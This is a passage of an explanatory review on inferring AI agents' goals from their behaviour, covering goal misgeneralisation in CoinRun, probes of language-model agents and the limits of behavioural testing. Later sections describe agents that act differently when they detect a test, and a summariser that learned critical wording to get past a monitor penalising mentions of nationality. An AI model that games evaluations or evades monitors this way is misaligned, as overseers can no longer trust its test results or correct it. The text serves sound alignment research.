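The classifiers still recognised at least 98% of the agents seeking wealth, but only 6% to 21% of those seeking safety. They labelled 99% of Llama 3.3-70B's episodes Lawful Good. Its questions averaged 40 words, against 14 for the original model, and Starace and Soule attribute the errors to such differences in style, not to poorer role-play. Retraining the classifiers might help, but it would require labelled traces from each new model, which an observer trying to infer an unfamiliar agent's objective doesn't have.

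### Is an assigned persona a fair stand-in for a learned objective?

Assigning an agent a persona gives researchers a known answer to check their inferences against, and one they can easily vary. It is also a realistic test for some purposes. For example, if a company secretly instructs its shopping agent to favour certain brands, that instruction is what an observer would want to infer from the agent's purchases.

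It is a poor substitute for a training reward, however. All 36 profiles used the same trained network, and the profile was part of the text it received. Under the definition used earlier for language models, that text is part of the state. A single policy and reward function could therefore cover every profile, with the agent acting differently because its state was different. The classifiers inferred a hidden part of the state, not differences between reward functions.

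The labels may not match the behaviour either. In one episode, a warden offered a Chaotic Evil agent power over helpless prisoners, and the agent reported the abuse to higher authorities. The scoring system still gave this choice 0.9 out of 1 for consistency with the agent's profile. Starace and Soule say evil agents often behaved protectively, probably because of Llama's safety training. In such cases, a prediction of good alignment would have described the action better than the label did.

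The researchers also kept only episodes in which the agent earned at least 70% of the available points for acting in character. This ensured that the profiles affected behaviour, but it removed episodes in which agents followed their instructions inconsistently, which would probably have been harder to classify. Researchers can't apply this filter to a deployed agent with an unknown objective, because they would need to know the objective to calculate the score.

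A closer test would be to train copies of a language model on different known rewards, give them all the same prompt, and infer each copy's reward from its traces.

### Predicting where an agent is going

An observer who doesn't know an agent's general objective may still be able to predict its immediate goal. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) simulated pedestrians who each walked to one of 24 destinations, such as places to eat or attend a class. Each pedestrian had fixed preferences, and some wrongly believed that certain places were closed.

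Doering and colleagues' neural network receives ten of a pedestrian's earlier paths, five recent ones and the current path so far. It estimates the pedestrian's preferences and beliefs, then uses these estimates and the current path to predict the destination. They compared the network with Bayesian inverse planning, which starts with how often the pedestrian visited each place and raises the probability of destinations that the current path approaches efficiently. This method is close to IRL with a softmax choice model and only 24 possible goals.

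The table shows how often each method's first choice was correct when the pedestrians had combinations of false beliefs not in the training data. Random guessing would be right 4% of the time.

| Share of path seen | Network, familiar pedestrians | Network, new pedestrians | Inverse planning, familiar | Inverse planning, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 19.4% | 17.3% | 24.8% | 29.8% |
| 50% | 34.4% | 38.0% | 34.0% | 39.8% |
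| 75% | 47.9% | 52.3% | 48.3% | 58.3% |
| 100% | 51.9% | 55.9% | 94.4% | 94.2% |

The network was about as accurate for new pedestrians as for familiar ones. The new pedestrians had different preferences, but they used the same map and chose routes in the same way, so this shows only modest generalisation. Inverse planning had the advantage of a nearly correct choice model, because the simulated pedestrians took almost the shortest route. The network did poorly on complete paths partly because it averaged over all the points, which diluted the information in the last point.

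Separating beliefs from preferences was harder. A pedestrian who stops visiting a café may have lost interest in it or may think it has closed. Both explanations predict the same visits until the pedestrian learns that the café is open. The network compares long-term habits with recent paths to tell them apart, but it identified false beliefs poorly, with an F1 score of 33%, where 100% means no missed or false detections. Removing its estimate of beliefs changed the accuracy of its destination predictions by less than one percentage point.

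During training, the network also received each pedestrian's true preferences, beliefs and destination from the simulator, information that an observer of real agents would lack. Doering and colleagues do not claim that behaviour alone would identify these variables.

In the most demanding test, the researchers changed a pedestrian's preferences or beliefs halfway along a path and made the same change to the network's estimates. The simulator then chose a new destination, which the network tried to predict. The network's first choice matched the simulator's 6% to 22% of the time, depending on the type of change and the group of pedestrians. The simulator's choice was among the network's top five 33% to 47% of the time, compared with about 21% for five destinations picked at random.

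## Does an inferred reward show what an agent is pursuing?

Correctly predicting where an agent is heading doesn't show why it is heading there. The reward the agent was trained on, a reward that fits its behaviour and the goal it is pursuing can all differ, even when the agent performs its task perfectly and an observer has recorded every move.

### The coin and the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The reward was 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the network still handled the obstacles competently, but it usually ignored the coin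 and ran to the end of the level.

In the training levels, the network reached the coin and the end of the level together. A reward for either one explains the training recordings equally well, so an observer could not tell from them which goal the network had learned. Langosco and colleagues compare this with non-identifiability in IRL. Training did not distinguish the two goals either, and the network learned the one that was apparently easier.

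This is called goal misgeneralisation. In a new environment, the agent keeps its abilities but appears to pursue something other than the training reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes this from goal misspecification, in which developers give a model an imperfect version of the goal they intended. In CoinRun, the reward was correct. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may produce goal misgeneralisation.

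Counting how often an agent gets the coin could hide the fact that it isn't pursuing the coin. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent, trained in the same way, that got the coin in 59.13% of the levels where the coin had moved. But a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the small difference may only reflect the trained agent's better survival. The trained agent mostly picked up coins that happened to be in its path.

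Moving the coin in a test shows which goal the network has learned. That goal can change if the coin's position also varies during training. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the network became much more likely to pursue the coin. Shah and colleagues found in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere.

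"Move right" described the network's behaviour better than "go to the end". When Langosco and colleagues made the final wall permeable, the network reached it 114 times and kept moving right through it every time. Yet the network's critic, the part that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values just before the wall, and whether the coin was visible made no discernible difference to them. The training code therefore suggests that the objective was the coin, the critic suggests the wall, and the behaviour suggests moving right, which is the only one of the three that predicted what the network did.

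### Preferences that training left open

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 agents to find coloured shapes in small mazes. Some agents learned to find one object, and others learned to find two in order. Brown and Young then put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, with 100 attempts for each of 276 pairs.

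Training did not specify how an agent should choose between two unfamiliar objects, but the choices were predictable. For the 108 agents trained without distracting objects, Brown and Young gave each object a score and modelled the choice between two objects as a softmax over their scores. In 89.7% of the pairs held out from fitting, the model correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

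Preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training raises the values of the rewarded object's features until they add up to a target. Suppose the target is 2 and all features are equally easy to learn. An agent trained to find red crosses values red at 1 and crosses at 1. If the developers then reward red rings, red is already worth 1, so training adds only 0.5 to red and 0.5 to rings. The agent would then prefer a black cross to a black ring, although it was last trained to find rings.

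An observer who saw only the second stage would see the agent reliably go to red rings and could not discover that it preferred crosses. The training history therefore contains evidence that is missing from the recordings. When Brown and Young fitted their model only to agents trained in one stage, it predicted the preferences of agents trained in two.

The details may not carry over to other systems. All the agents had the same type of network and learning algorithm, and a version of the model that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well. These agents also relied more on shape than on colour, whereas an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to find a yellow line relied more on colour, choosing a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

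### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value the reward signal as their main goal. Reward strengthens the computations that led to it, so rewarding a robot for picking up rubbish strengthens its ability to recognise rubbish and its tendency to seek it. The robot need not represent the reward at all. For example, the dot-player that learned by gradient ascent never received its reward as an input, and it would play the same way if its developers deleted the code that calculated the reward after training.

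The argument is weaker for an agent that predicts the reward of several plans and picks the best, because it does use an estimate of reward. A capable language model might also know enough about its training to aim for high scores. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that training would strongly favour the behaviour of a reward-seeker, but also that of an agent with a collection of context-dependent habits or almost any long-term goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that the assumptions that make reward-seeking plausible also make several similar motivations plausible. According to a follow-up essay, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, agents with different motivations could behave almost identically in training but very differently once deployed. The essay acknowledges that the model leaves out how an agent's motivations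 might change as it reflects on them. Determining which of these possible motivations a particular agent has requires evidence about that agent.

Describing an agent in terms of goals can still be useful, without any claim about its internal workings, if this predicts its behaviour better than a description without goals. Langosco and colleagues tested this in a grid world. They calculated how probable each trajectory was if the agent was heading for some square, and if it was following an arbitrary rule with no goal. The probability of being goal-directed was above 99.9% for an agent that went to the target's old location, and 6.7% for one that had memorised a route and got stuck when it started somewhere else.

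By this standard, "moves right" describes the CoinRun network well because it predicted what would happen at the permeable wall. A reward for doing whatever the agent has already done predicts nothing about a new level, so it is a poor description. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation, which requires a list of candidate goals, quickly becomes impractical in larger problems.

### A language model with a blurred map

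An agent may make a wrong move because it has a different goal or because it has misread its surroundings. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to separate these explanations by examining the agent's internal representations. They gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid and told it to move to a goal square, one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from completely open to maze-like.

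The model's moves became less accurate as the grids grew larger and more cluttered. Rotating a grid, reflecting it or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference. When the model needed a key to open a door, it always collected the key and reached the goal. But when the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of trajectories, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards the key.

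An observer using IRL might conclude that the model valued keys. Arghal and colleagues suggest instead that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes interfered with how it followed its instructions. The moves alone fit both explanations.

The researchers then trained small neural networks, called probes, to predict each square's contents from the model's internal activity. The probes were right for about 70% of squares. They placed the agent and the goal less than two squares from their true positions on average, but recovered little detail about the walls. If the decoded map had been correct, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid would have been optimal.

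With the decoded maps, many of the model's mistakes in harder grids looked like sensible moves by an agent with an imprecise representation of where things were. From behaviour alone, the model had seemed to pursue the goal less reliably in those grids.

The 57.9% is weaker evidence for this interpretation than it seems, because any altered map would make some mistakes optimal by chance. The share was highest, at 88%, in fairly open grids, where two of the four moves are often optimal, and lowest, at 37%, in mazes. Across all moves, the model's choices were optimal on the true map about 87% of the time and on the decoded map 82.5% of the time, so the decoded map predicted the model's moves less well. Allowing several possible positions for the agent and the goal reversed this result, but it also made more moves count as optimal.

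Arghal and colleagues could also decode some of the model's plans. From activity recorded just after the model finished reasoning, they predicted its first move correctly 66.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They predicted the first five moves together correctly at most 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. But changing the activity in a single layer at the positions the probes had read did not change the model's moves. The moves changed only when they altered all layers at once, and only at certain other positions. The probes therefore found information about the goal, but the experiments did not show that the model used it at the positions the probes had read.

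### When actions don't follow from beliefs

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, applied IRL to the same language model in a 9-by-9 grid with a key and a locked door. They used probes to estimate where the model believed it was, and inferred a value for each state from 3,194 of its moves. Their method assumes that the model makes a softmax choice between the states one step away. The value inferred for a state therefore includes whatever that state might lead to later, so it is not strictly a reward.

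They then measured the belief-action gap, which is how much less each move was worth than the best one, given the model's apparent beliefs and values. Suppose the model assigns a 70% probability to being in a square where going right is worth 1 and going up is worth 0, and a 30% probability to being in a square where these values are reversed. Going right is then worth 0.7 on average and going up 0.3, so if the model goes up, the gap is 0.4.

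The average gap fell from 0.467 when the model had to move without reasoning to 0.268 after it had reasoned. Its decoded beliefs also became less precise. The probes identified its exact square 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% afterwards. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make actions more consistent with beliefs without making the beliefs more precise.

The size of the gap depends on the inferred values, which predicted the model's moves poorly. On states held out from the fitting, they correctly predicted its move 29.2% of the time before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers fitted the values for before and after reasoning separately, so some of the change in the gap may come from differences in the fitted values rather than in the model's choices.

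A related experiment with a four-room grid kept the internal activity the same but replaced the model's own moves with optimal ones. Accuracy rose from 45.4% to 96.0%. The activity therefore contained almost everything needed to rank the moves correctly, although the model's choices did not follow that ranking closely. Some of the difference was unavoidable because the model chose partly at random, so no set of values could predict its moves perfectly. But the same activity could support two different value functions, so finding values that fit an agent's internal activity doesn't show that the agent acts on them.

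In three cases, the model tried to walk into a wall even though, in a separate query, it correctly reported that the way was blocked. An observer who saw only the moves might infer that the model lacked information about the wall, or that its objective favoured staying where it was. The reports make the first explanation less likely, although the query may have brought out information that the model had not used when it moved.

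The model's written reasoning had a much clearer effect on its choices. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning and added a sentence saying the model's second choice was correct. The model switched every time if the probability of its first choice was below 70%, and 62.5% of the time if that probability was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the choice in 9.6% of cases. The task and the model's parameters stayed the same, so an observer who did not see the added sentence could mistake its effect for a different preference.

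This limits what an agent's actions can reveal about its motives. When an agent fails to act on a belief, IRL can explain the failure only through the reward or the choice model. The ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann described therefore remains even for an agent whose task and surroundings the researchers knew completely.

### If the agent can recognise a test

An agent might also behave differently because it has noticed that someone is testing it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that behavioural tests cannot identify an agent's objective under three assumptions:

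1. The evaluator sees the agent's behaviour in only a finite set of situations.
2. The agent's policy can depend on a cue that is correlated with being tested.
3. At least two possible objectives lead to the same behaviour in all the tested situations and to different behaviour elsewhere.

Under these assumptions, the two objectives give every possible test result the same probability, so no analysis of the results can separate them.

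The argument depends mostly on the third assumption. If two objectives differ only outside the tests, the tests cannot distinguish them, whether or not the agent can recognise a test. In the CoinRun example, the network does not recognise tests. If every new test contains the cue, the agent can treat them all alike, which can make additional tests useless.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated bridge over lava. The bridge has guardrails in every test but in only half of the layouts in use. One agent always steers away from the lava, and the other takes a risky shortcut when the guardrails are missing. Over 100,000 test episodes each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In use, the rates were 0.024% and 48.4%. Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model to follow different policies depending on an explicit cue. This shows that such models can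 exist, but not that ordinary training produces them.

The paper also gives an upper limit on how much an agent's behaviour can change between testing and use. If testing and use are equally common, the probability of any action can differ between them by at most √(2I), where I is the information, in nats, that the agent's observations give about which situation it is in. A cue that lets the agent guess correctly 60% of the time gives an I of about 0.02, so the difference is at most 20 percentage points. If the cue is unmistakable, the formula allows any difference.

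Removing obvious cues may therefore help, but I covers everything the agent observes, including the task itself. If real tasks look different from the tests, I is large even without those cues. Even an extra 0.1% chance of a harmful action per decision would lead to about 1,000 more harmful actions in a million decisions.

The theorem is correct, but it applies only to a fixed set of tests and does not establish how likely an agent is to have an objective that those tests would miss. In the lava example, a few tests without guardrails would have exposed the second agent.

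### Changing one thing at a time

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, argue for tests of this kind. They point out that a score can't identify an agent's strategy if different strategies can earn the same score. For example, one shopping agent might recommend highly rated products while another works out what the user wants. If users buy what either agent recommends, the agents look equally good. An evaluator could tell them apart by changing the ratings but not the user's preferences.

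This is the same principle as moving the coin or giving a player a new opponent. It partly answers Santos-Grueiro's argument, because an evaluator who can vary the suspected cue is not limited to a fixed set of tests. But the evaluator has to suspect the right cue. Langosco and colleagues knew that the coin and the end of the level always went together because they had designed the levels that way. In a large model's training data, thousands of features may occur together without anyone noticing. Varied tests can rule out many objectives, but they cannot show that all the remaining candidates would lead to the same behaviour in use.

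The results of such tests can also be hard to express as a reward. In an experiment on shopping websites by Cherep and colleagues, language-model agents were far more sensitive than people to prices, ratings and nudges (small changes in how a choice is presented). If a nudge changes which product an agent buys, an observer could say that the agent values the nudged product more or that the nudge interferes with its choice, and both accounts could predict the same purchases.

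There may be no fact about which inferred goal is an agent's real one. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that identifying a language model's beliefs and goals is difficult at best, and that the evidence may not determine a single answer. The CoinRun network has the same problem on a small scale. Its behaviour at the permeable wall is definite, but its critic and its policy point to different goals, and neither has to be the network's real goal. Researchers can still test the more modest claim that an inferred reward predicts what the agent will do next.

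### Evidence from inside the agent

Evidence from inside the agent's network could help most where several explanations predict the same behaviour in every test an evaluator can run. For instance, a policy that changes its behaviour when it detects a test must compute something that depends on the cue it detects. A researcher might find that computation before the agent meets a situation where the change in behaviour matters.

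A probe that reads the right information is not enough to find an agent's goal. Okcu and colleagues could estimate how decided the model was from its activity during reasoning. But pushing that activity in a direction associated with a particular move produced the move in only 3.6% of cases, the same as pushing it in a random direction. Replacing all the activity in a 12-token window with activity from another decision produced that decision's move in at most 20.8% of cases. These failures don't prove that the model ignored the information, because the researchers may have edited the wrong places. A more convincing result would be an edit to a supposed goal that sent the agent somewhere new, by a sensible route, in situations the researchers had not used to find that goal.

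Methods meant to detect goals also need test cases where the answer is known. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack these for strategic deception, which means acting in order to give someone a false belief. An opossum plays dead by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs to mislead an opponent. In a language model, these two kinds of deception can be hard to tell apart. Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained to summarise loan applications for another copy of itself, with a reward that favoured certain nationalities and a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups in more critical language. It may have planned to get past the monitor, or it may have acquired a habit of writing this way.

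Researchers can create examples of deception by training a model to deceive or telling it to play a deceptive character. But the trained model may only be responding to a trigger, and the model playing a character may only be following instructions. A detector that worked on both could still miss an agent that deceives people to pursue its own goal, and researchers have no confirmed example of such an agent to test it on.
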